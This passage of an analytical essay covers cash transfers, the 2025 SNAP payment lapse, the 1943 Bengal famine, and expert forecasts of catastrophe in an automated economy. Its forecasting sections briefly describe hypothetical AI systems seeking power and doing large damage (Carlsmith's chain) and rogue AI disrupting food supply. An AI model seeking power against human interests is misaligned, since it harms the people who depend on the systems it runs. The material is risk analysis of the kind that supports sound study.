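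*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) found that infant mortality fell by 48 percent among households in rural Kenya that received cash grants from GiveDirectly, according to TIME (2026). Better food may explain only part of the fall. GiveDirectly's chief executive points out that a pregnant woman also needs the fare to see a doctor.

Some benefits last for years after a single grant. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that Kenyan households were spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later. Ugandan men who had received grants were more likely to be in skilled trades 12 years later and reported less food insecurity during the pandemic. These gains came largely through work. If machines did the work of Ugandan carpenters and tailors more cheaply, a one-off grant would probably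 stop helping soon after the family had spent it, and the family would need ongoing payments instead.

### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, ran a similar trial in Texas and Illinois. Beginning in late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month.

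Recipients spent about $67 a month more on food than the comparison group and worked an hour or two less each week. Their food security improved considerably in the first year, but the improvement didn't last, even though the payments continued.

A thousand dollars is several times what one person needs for a month of plain food, so the fading result can't mean that the payment was too small to buy food. People also had rent, car repairs and relatives to pay for, and a household can spend its extra income on a better flat and then run short again. A government using transfers to secure food would therefore have to consider people's other bills. It could instead restrict the money to food, as SNAP does, although that also frees up cash for other things.

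Both trials measured the effects of payments that arrived on time. Neither tested how people would cope if payments stopped without warning, and no ethics committee would have allowed such a test.

### Why SNAP stopped while shops stayed full

Each month, SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, puts money on a card that American shops accept for food. State agencies calculate what each household should get and send a file to a company that loads the cards. The federal government pays for the food.

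Much of the US government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. October's SNAP food benefits went out normally, but on 10 October USDA told states to hold back the benefit files for November, according to its *Impact of the Government Lapse on November Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. November's benefits came to about $8 billion, or roughly $190 per person, a little over $6 a day.

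USDA had about $4.5 billion in a contingency fund. USDA argued in its memo that it could legally use this money only to top up benefits that Congress had already funded, and that it needed the money for disasters such as hurricanes. States that paid for the benefits themselves could not expect repayment. Three lower courts disagreed with USDA about the contingency fund, according to GBH's *SNAP funding pause to soon end but anxiety and anger may linger* (2025), and two judges said USDA should draw on other funds to pay the rest. The administration replied that it needed those other funds for children's meals. The president of the Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), a campaign group, called the suspension "a policy choice".

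Farms, warehouses and the card network were all working normally. Shops had no reason to close, because SNAP pays for somewhat less than a tenth of the food Americans buy to eat at home. In an economy where most customers lived on transfers, the same dispute would cost shops most of their sales. A supermarket might get through two weeks of lost sales on credit, but a long stoppage of payments could eventually empty its shelves.

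When SNAP households were paid depended heavily on where they lived. A federal court ordered full payment on 6 and 7 November, and some states sent their payment files at once. The Supreme Court then paused the order. According to a report cited in Georgetown Law's *The Battle Over SNAP Benefits and its Aftermath*, the administration demanded that states "undo" the full payments. The table draws on FRAC's *Government Shutdown SNAP State Communications Tracker* (2025), the Nutrition Policy Institute's *November 2025 SNAP Benefit Disruption* (2025) for California, and Adams, Figueroa and Bean's *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown* (2026) for South Carolina.

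| State | What happened to November's benefits |
|---|---|
| California | Full payment began on 6 November, too late for the 60% of recipients normally paid before then |
| Kansas | Full payment to everyone by the end of 7 November |
| Iowa | Partial payment planned, as of 8 November |
| Indiana | At least a week needed to recalculate benefits at 65% |
| South Carolina | Full payment on 14 November, up to 14 days late |

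Congress reopened the government on 12 November, but many states didn't finish paying benefits until the 18th. In Indiana, partial payments took longer to prepare than full ones because the state had to recalculate every household's amount, whereas its files for full benefits followed the usual formula.

### How people managed without the money

Propel's *Lasting impact* (2025) is the largest survey of the interruption. Propel, which makes a phone app for checking benefit card balances, surveyed more than 8,900 SNAP households between 31 October and 4 December. Early in the lapse, 72 percent said they didn't have enough food, benefits or money to meet their basic needs. After November's payment arrived, 49 percent still said so.

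The drop of 23 percentage points is a better measure of the harm from the delay than the 72 percent figure, because many of these families are short of money in a normal month. The drop is still uncertain, because app users are not a random sample of SNAP recipients (they all have phones, for example) and people in trouble may have been more willing to answer. Propel was also raising money for affected families at the time.

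Propel's *December 2025 Pulse Survey* (2025) also compared households by when they were paid. Of 5,785 households, 57 percent said their November payment came late, 33 percent said it was on time and 9 percent said it was early. Skipped meals, smaller portions, trips to food pantries and help from relatives or friends were all more than twice as common in the late group. This comparison is closer to an experiment because families don't choose their payment dates. But the groups came from different states and may have differed in other ways, and hungry people are more likely to remember that the money was late. Comparing whole states by payment date, using shop or benefit records, would be more convincing, and Adams and colleagues call for research with such records.

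A national survey by Purdue University, which Adams and colleagues cite, wasn't limited to app users. It found that food insecurity rose from 13.3 percent in October to 16 percent in November, the steepest rise of the year. The shutdown had also stopped many federal workers' pay, so the interruption of SNAP wasn't the only cause.

Weekly grocery spending by SNAP households fell before any payment was late, from $233 in early October to $210 by October 26, according to the market-research firm Numerator. Numerator attributes the fall to worry about the shutdown, but some of it is probably ordinary, because households tend to spend most just after their benefits arrive and run low by the end of the month.

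Adams and colleagues surveyed 55 mothers and other female caregivers in South Carolina, most of whom had their benefits delayed. About 44 percent found new ways to get food, usually from food banks or relatives. Some bought food that would keep instead of fresh food, or paid for groceries in instalments. One wrote, "We have literally starved." The women came from a trial that had recruited families at risk of food insecurity, so they were probably worse off than most recipients.

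Charities coped well with the strain. The Nutrition Policy Institute reports on visits by University of California researchers and volunteers to 12 food distribution sites between 8 and 17 November. Staff at five sites said people had started queueing between 3:30 and 6 in the morning. Eight sites were busier than usual because of the missing benefits, mostly by 5 to 25 percent. Three sites ran out of food entirely, but everyone left with something. The sites were a convenience sample, and California had already begun paying benefits by the first visit, so the observers missed the worst days.

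Food was available to anyone with money, including food banks. In the week of 27 October, food banks bought nearly 325 percent more through Feeding America's purchasing programme than they had a year earlier. But they are far too small to replace SNAP. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that SNAP provides nine meals for each one from a food pantry, so if every pantry had given out 50 percent more food, they would have replaced about 6 percent of the meals SNAP provides. Propel and GiveDirectly raised $12 million for 238,153 families, about $50 per family, or eight days of benefits for one person.

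Families and friends probably helped more. In Propel's survey, between 40 and 48 percent of respondents borrowed money or food from them. Friends can lend when they have wages, but if nearly everyone lived on the same transfer, a missed payment would leave lenders and borrowers short on the same day. Savings wouldn't last long either. About 60 percent of the households in Propel's December survey had less than $25 in cash, and $25 would replace one person's SNAP benefit for about four days.

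### Losing benefits to paperwork

Food benefits also stop for individual families in years without a shutdown. According to *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025), 24 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 in families receiving SNAP had their benefits stopped or interrupted within a year. More than half of them (13 percent of all the adults) had trouble renewing their eligibility on time. Of this group, 40 percent said they didn't have enough time after the notice came, and 32 percent said they never got one.

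Some families who lost benefits no longer qualified, and a programme for poor people has to stop paying those who become richer. An equal payment to every adult, as in the Kenyan villages, would avoid most of the paperwork of checking who qualifies, though it would cost much more. It would still need a register of who is alive and where to send the money.

A change in the law can do more lasting harm than a late payment. CBPP (2026), a Washington research group that supports more generous benefits, reports that the number of people on SNAP fell by more than 4 million, or 10 percent, between July 2025 and March 2026, while unemployment stayed flat and grocery prices rose. It attributes the drop to a law passed in July 2025 and the extra paperwork that followed. From October 2027, most states will have to pay between 5 and 15 percent of the cost of benefits, which will give them a reason to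 want fewer recipients.

The effect on hunger will take time to measure. The Urban Institute's *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2025, As Safety Net Cuts Loom* (2026) found that 24.2 percent of American adults reported household food insecurity in the year to December 2025, but the rate among working-age adults had been high since 2023.

### Bengal in 1943

SNAP households lost one part of their entitlement for a couple of weeks. In 1943, millions of people in Bengal, then a province of British India, lost nearly all of theirs, and most estimates of the death toll are between two and three million.

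Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* that the harvest couldn't explain this. By his figures, Bengal had only about 5 percent less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and 13 percent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the war had brought soldiers, factories and government spending to Calcutta. Rice prices more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm labourers' wages hardly moved, so a day's wage bought less than half as much rice as before.

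Fishermen and village barbers earned less as food prices rose, because their customers were spending everything on rice and put off buying fish or having a haircut. Peasants who grew rice, and sharecroppers who took their share of the crop in rice, were much less likely to starve because they depended less on wages or customers.

Other scholars think the food shortage was much larger. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued that Sen relied on crop statistics too poor to support such exact comparisons. The historian Mark Tauger pointed to a fungal disease that ruined much of the rice at two research stations in 1942, and thought the province's harvest might have been far smaller than official figures showed. Japan's conquest of Burma had also cut off a source of imported rice. Sen answered that even a larger shortage would not explain why labourers died and landowners didn't.

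The dispute matters for transfers because money can redistribute food within Bengal but can't increase the total. Suppose 100 people need 100 rations and there are 95. If the poorest get enough money, everyone can eat a little less and live. If there are only 70, giving the poorest money mainly pushes up the price, and somebody has to bring in rice or ration what there is. Bengal needed both money and rice, but other Indian provinces restricted grain exports to it, and London turned down most requests for ships to carry grain.

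The colonial government's Famine Code required it to provide relief, including paid work and food, once it declared a famine, but it never declared one. The acting governor explained privately that Bengal didn't have the food to supply the rations that the code prescribed, so the code's promise of support was worthless to village labourers.

The authorities and large employers supplied subsidised rice to workers in Calcutta's factories, docks and offices because the war effort depended on them. It did not depend in the same way on the rural poor, and many who walked to the city to beg died on its streets. This illustrates the argument that governments look after people they need.

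### Who can make a government pay

Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Serious relief in Bengal began only in the autumn of 1943, after *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the dying and attacked the government in its editorials. Independent India has had severe droughts and food shortages, but no famine on the scale of 1943. China had no free press or opposition when tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961.

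He also compared four African countries in the early 1980s. Food production fell by 11 or 12 percent in Sudan and Ethiopia, which had famines. It fell further in Botswana (17 percent) and Zimbabwe (38 percent), but neither had a famine. Their elected governments paid for public employment and handed out food. A government with enough money and a reason to spend it can evidently make up for a very bad harvest.

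People died of hunger in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, although both had elected governments. These cases are hard to reconcile with Sen's claim that famines don't happen in functioning democracies. A defender of Sen can reply that these democracies didn't function well or that too few people died for it to count as a famine, but if every failure shows that a democracy wasn't functioning, the claim can't be wrong. It is safer to say that elections and newspapers make famine much less likely.

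Sen never thought elections and a free press prevented ordinary hunger, which India still has on a large scale. A famine gets more press coverage than a family that loses its benefits because a renewal letter came too late. SNAP's missed payment in November 2025 led to lawsuits, front-page stories and a settlement within two weeks, whereas the loss of more than 4 million recipients between July 2025 and March 2026 drew much less attention.

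Air traffic controllers, like voters and judges, put pressure on Washington. They had been working without pay, and as more of them stayed away, the government ordered airlines to cancel flights at 40 large airports from 7 November. Senators reached their deal that weekend. The cancelled flights probably contributed, though nobody can say how much. If software had run the control towers, the planes would have kept flying and SNAP recipients would have lost the benefit of that pressure.

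Every transfer described here came from an economy in which people did most of the work, and none of the trials tested payments to people whose labour and taxes the payer did not need. Foundations and private donors funded the Kenyan trial with fortunes made in such economies. SNAP relies on federal taxes, much of them on wages, and many recipients work. Just over half of the women in the South Carolina survey had a job. They could vote, and their employers and the shops where they spent their benefits needed them.

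Automation would also give recipients more electoral power. Sen noted that famines rarely threaten more than a tenth of a population, so the victims can't win an election alone and need other voters to care about them. SNAP recipients are about 12 percent of Americans. If most adults lived on transfers, no party could win an honest election while proposing to end the payments. That protection would depend on elections being honest, and it wouldn't extend to recipients abroad. A Kenyan villager whose payments came from taxes on American machines couldn't vote in the country that could cancel them.

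## Expert estimates of how likely collapse is

No highly automated economy has existed, so estimates of how likely the food supply in one is to collapse have to rely on people's judgement instead of counts of past cases. Published estimates of disaster range from far below 1 percent to 80 percent, partly because they describe very different disasters.

In structured expert elicitation, researchers ask experts the same carefully defined questions and combine their answers. In a forecasting tournament, forecasters can also debate one another and win prizes for accuracy. An individual can instead give their own estimate, as Barnett did for the chance of wages falling below subsistence.

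Engineers often use fault trees to estimate the chance of an unwanted outcome, such as a town without bread. They work back from the outcome to the failures that could cause it, then combine the chances of those failures, as in the earlier calculation for a bread supply chain with fifty parts. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves break, but nobody has such records for governments that depend on machines for their revenue.

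### Food and unrest in Britain

The elicitation that deals most directly with food concerns the UK. In *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System*, Jones, Bridle and colleagues (2023) surveyed 58 experts from universities, government, farming, insurance, retail and charities. They asked what might have led to a hypothetical year in which more than 30,000 people in the UK suffered violent injuries through looting, strikes, demonstrations or crime. This outcome doesn't require anyone to starve. The injury rate would be roughly 1 person in 2,000, or ten times the rate in the London riots of 2011.

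| Chance of such unrest | Experts choosing it, next 10 years | Experts choosing it, next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 59% | About 20% |
| 20 to 50% | 38% | 45% |
| 50 to 80% | 3% | Nearly 25% |
| Over 80% | None | 10% |

A constant 12 percent chance per decade gives about a 47 percent chance over five decades, so the experts' higher answers for 50 years don't necessarily mean that they expect Britain to become more dangerous.

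These answers cover unrest from any cause, not just food riots. Jones and colleagues then asked the experts to suppose that unrest had happened and to choose between two food problems that might have contributed. They report that 29 percent of the experts saw a greater than 20 percent chance of unrest due to weather disrupting food distribution. The questions don't quite support this, because an expert might have expected the unrest to start over something else.

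Over 80 percent of the experts thought a distribution problem, with pockets of hunger in a country that had enough calories, was the more likely cause over the next ten years. For the next 50 years, 57 percent chose a shortage of food in the country as a whole. Britain had a mild distribution problem in 2020, when mills had plenty of flour but packed most of it in tankers or in sacks of about 16 kilograms for bakeries. They couldn't switch to small bags fast enough to supply everyone who had started baking at home.

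Each expert could choose up to three likely causes of a distribution problem in the next ten years. About two-thirds chose extreme weather, and between 40 and 50 percent chose trade restrictions, strikes or a financial crash. Around 20 percent chose "computer virus, rogue AI or similar", about as many as chose a failure of the electricity supply. These figures are the share of experts who ranked each cause among the most likely, not the probability they gave it.

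Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine may have influenced the experts' answers, and that the experts may have avoided unusual causes that are hard to quantify. They offer the results as a guide to planning rather than a prediction.

### The chance of losing industry

The simulations of farming without electricity assume the power has already failed. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares preparing for a loss of industry with AI safety research as uses of charitable money. That comparison depends on how likely such a failure is.

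They used the Monte Carlo method, in which each uncertain input is a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a random value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. Their first model relied largely on Denkenberger's ranges and a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good. The second used the judgements of one co-author, Anders Sandberg.

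| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a worldwide loss of industry | 0.01 to 1% | 0.05 to 0.15% |
| The same chance over a century, if it stays constant | 1 to 63% | 5 to 14% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of world industry | 0.1 to 10% | 0.1 to 1% |
| Confidence that the next dollar does more good if spent on loss of industry | Over 99% | 99% |
| Confidence that the last dollar of a $30 million to $50 million programme does | 88% | 50% |

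The 88 percent comes from a comparison of two ways of spending money and is not the chance of collapse. Preparing for a loss of industry does well in that comparison partly because so few people had worked on it. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that less than $100,000 had been spent directly on such preparation, whereas for AI safety research they estimated the value of adding money to an expected $3 billion.

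The estimates of yearly probability are based on little data. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate of about a 1 in 3,000 chance each year of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, while the estimate in another study is more than one per century. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimate for a worldwide cyberattack on power grids.

The conference poll was crude as well. Respondents estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy, and half chose the band from 10 to 100 percent. The model used 30 percent for all of them, so a respondent who expected a serious setback counted the same as one who expected the end of civilisation.

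Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion about the next dollar by moving inputs to the unfavourable ends of their ranges. They had to move seven inputs at once to reverse the first model's result and four to reverse the second's. The test is reassuring only if the ranges are wide enough, and the same few people chose most of them.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

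The figures below are medians. The all-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
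| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Ten percent of humanity is now about 820 million people. The famine in China between 1958 and 1961 killed tens of millions, on the order of 1 percent of the world's population at the time, so it would have fallen far short of a 10 percent threshold.

The contest's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant events they rewarded people who best predicted what the other participants would say. The winners tended to give lower estimates of risk. They may have had better judgement in general, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They did better mainly at guessing what other superforecasters thought.

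Some of the participants' arguments apply to food. Those who gave high estimates mentioned that supply chains could be attacked and that machines could use up resources people need to survive. They expected companies to put AI in charge of critical systems because it would be much more efficient, while others thought companies would consider this too dangerous. The use of automated warehouses and ordering software suggests that the first group is right about food, at least while the systems are useful and fail only occasionally.

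In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the lower figures cover only extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question didn't specify a cause.

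### How the forecasters have done since

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI had improved much faster than most participants expected. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results AI achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters saw only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

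This weakens one argument for low estimates, that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't show that the experts were right about the danger. The experts were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of the risk by 2100.

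The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 under two assumptions about AI progress. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The second assumption is much closer to high automation.

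In its first survey, the panel gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the other two, the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4 to 8 percent, though this estimate is rough because it combines two surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the panel's slow scenario was extremely aggressive. However, panellists chose whichever scenario fitted best, so anyone who expected even less progress could still choose the slow one.

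The 2026 survey included a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A faulty update that stopped a country's food depots could conceivably do that much damage, although the forecasters weren't asked about food.

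### A failure analysis without a probability

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki examine how a disaster would have to unfold but give no probability for it. They distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future but might still be prosperous and well fed.

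Sienicki and Sienicki trace a disaster from the first fault through its spread, failed attempts to stop it, and failure to recover. For food, faulty software might stop the mills in one country and then those of its neighbours. For a collapse, engineers would have to fail to restore the software, famine would have to follow, and the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the whole sequence. The attack on JBS, for example, showed that criminals could halt meat plants on two continents, but the company reopened most of them within days.

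Extinction needs even more explanation, because people live in many different places and conditions, and some would probably adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one route to disaster may leave others open. Their framework can help find missing steps in an argument, but it can't help a reader choose between a probability of 0.1 percent and one of 10 percent, because it omits the likelihood scores that engineers give each failure in a standard failure-mode analysis.

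### What Duvenaud means by doom

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that the chance of "doom" by 2100 was roughly 70 to 80 percent. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. People might not literally be dead in such a world; for example, someone might have copied their minds badly into computers and never run the copies. He would also count it as doom if machines had replaced most of humanity and were leading fairly interesting lives.

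When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a flourishing civilisation of machines counted as a good outcome, Duvenaud lowered it to 5 or 10 percent. Most of the remaining risk was that some permanent ruling power would impose the wrong values. The estimate fell because fewer futures counted as bad, while Duvenaud's expectations about what would happen stayed the same.

In Duvenaud's account, hunger comes only after a long period of cheap goods and luxury apartments. The machine economy keeps doubling until land or energy becomes scarce, and some people can no longer afford either. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and thought it plausible that people would keep receiving a small share of the machines' output forever. The 70 to 80 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely people are to starve.

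### The missing forecast of hunger

No published forecast appears to estimate how many people would go hungry if machines did most of the work. Most famines wouldn't even count as the events that existing forecasts cover. The last column of the table shows whether each event would include a famine that killed three million people, about as many as died in Bengal in 1943 by the higher estimates.

| Source | Event | Would a famine that killed 3 million count? |
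|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | More than 30,000 violent injuries in the UK in a year | Only if it caused that much violence in the UK |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | Worldwide loss of industry | No, unless industry had failed as well |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Yes, if AI caused it |
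| Duvenaud | Almost everything Duvenaud values is destroyed | No |

Among optimistic sources, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* comes closest to estimating how likely collapse is. It forecasts a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid, which would be hard to achieve if a large part of the population were starving. But average life expectancy could rise that much while a minority went hungry.

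Researchers could easily write a suitable question. They could ask forecasters what share of the world's people will be hungry in 2040 if AI progress is rapid, and what share if it is slow. UN agencies publish this share every year (it was 7.8 percent in 2025), so researchers could eventually check the answers. They would also learn whether forecasters expect automation to reduce hunger, which they cannot learn from any of the questions about catastrophe.

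### Why careful people disagree so widely

Suppose that a country's food supply collapses only if five things all happen:

1. Machines take over most of the work of producing and delivering food.
2. Companies let their manual fallbacks lapse.
3. A common-cause failure stops deliveries for months.
4. The system that pays transfers fails too.
5. Other countries can't or won't send enough food.

Two forecasters agree that each of these has a 30 percent chance. The first treats them as independent and multiplies:

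0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or about 0.2 percent

The second thinks that high automation makes all the other steps much likelier. Companies have less reason to keep people who can work by hand, payments depend on the same networks as the mills, and neighbouring countries may run the same software. If the first step happens, the second forecaster gives each later step an 80 percent chance:

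0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.123, or about 12 percent

The second forecaster's answer is about 50 times the first's, even though both gave each step the same overall chance. The second forecaster can still give each later step a 30 percent chance overall by giving it about a 9 percent chance if machines don't take over. Asking the forecasters about each step separately would not reveal this disagreement.

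The first step could also make the later ones less likely, perhaps because automation would make a country rich enough to afford spare mills, full warehouses and several payment systems. If the first step reduced the chance of each later one to 10 percent, the chance of collapse would be only 0.003 percent. An estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster expects people to respond to automation by dropping precautions or adding more.

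Small differences on each step also compound. In another exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, a more than 160-fold difference. With a chain of five steps, someone could reach the higher figure by giving each step a probability of about 72 percent and the lower one by giving each about 26 percent, neither of which looks unreasonable for a single step.

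The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power by 2070. He then gave an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40 percent that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65 percent that some of them would seek power in ways that did over $1 trillion of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, about 14 percent. Including further steps, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 percent.

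However, a chain covers only one route to collapse. Ten independent routes, each with a 0.24 percent chance, would together give about a 2.4 percent chance of collapse, so someone who analyses a single route carefully may still underestimate the total.

Discussion hasn't resolved these differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides' forecasts barely changed during the 2022 tournament, despite four months of argument and prizes for persuading others. Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts about AI, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

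### Criticisms and the forecasters' replies

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that people mostly describe extinction risk from AI in vague terms, without a step-by-step account of how it would happen. This is a fair criticism of the term "doom". Duvenaud accepts that claims about disempowerment are hard to pin down and says that colleagues are developing an index to measure it. The tournament's organisers avoided the problem by setting exact thresholds, but these exclude every disaster that kills fewer than hundreds of millions of people.

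The choice of respondents is harder to defend. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers had already warned that the experts weren't representative of their fields, but people who quote "the median expert" rarely repeat the warning.

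The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave answers about a million times lower than people who used percentages, which is like the difference between 1 in 20 million and 5 percent. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who were used to probabilities. Another commenter answered that even a thousandfold effect would transform the results. Nobody in the exchange could cite a test of the effect on experts.

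Long-range forecasts are also less reliable. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis in which predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were less accurate when the outcome was further away. The institute doesn't dispute this difficulty and plans to compare the tournament's forecasts with events in 2030 and 2050, which may show whose long-range judgement deserves more trust.

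Forecasters have considered adaptation. Tournament participants argued that people would defend themselves, and some of the 2026 panel expected smaller accidents to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Jones and colleagues point out that rationing, changed diets and home growing got Britain through the shortages of the world wars. But readers can't tell from a single percentage how much adaptation a forecaster assumed. Two forecasters might both say 5 percent, one because they think failures are rare and the other because they think failures are common but people usually cope. They would recommend very different precautions.

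*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) criticises studying dangers such as asteroids or pandemics one at a time. It argues that much of the risk lies in how vulnerable society is and in how one failure sets off others. The British experts made the same point about food, and several thought a combination of causes was more likely than a single cause. One said that markets and governments panic after each shock, so that "when the next thing happens everything is more jittery".

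The superforecasters seem to have left some room for combinations of threats. Their separate estimates of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.5 percent, but they put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1 percent. The gap is only suggestive, because medians don't add up exactly. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may be more pessimistic in general, or they may believe that society would cope badly with any large shock. If so, they have already allowed for much of what Arnscheidt and colleagues say forecasters neglect.
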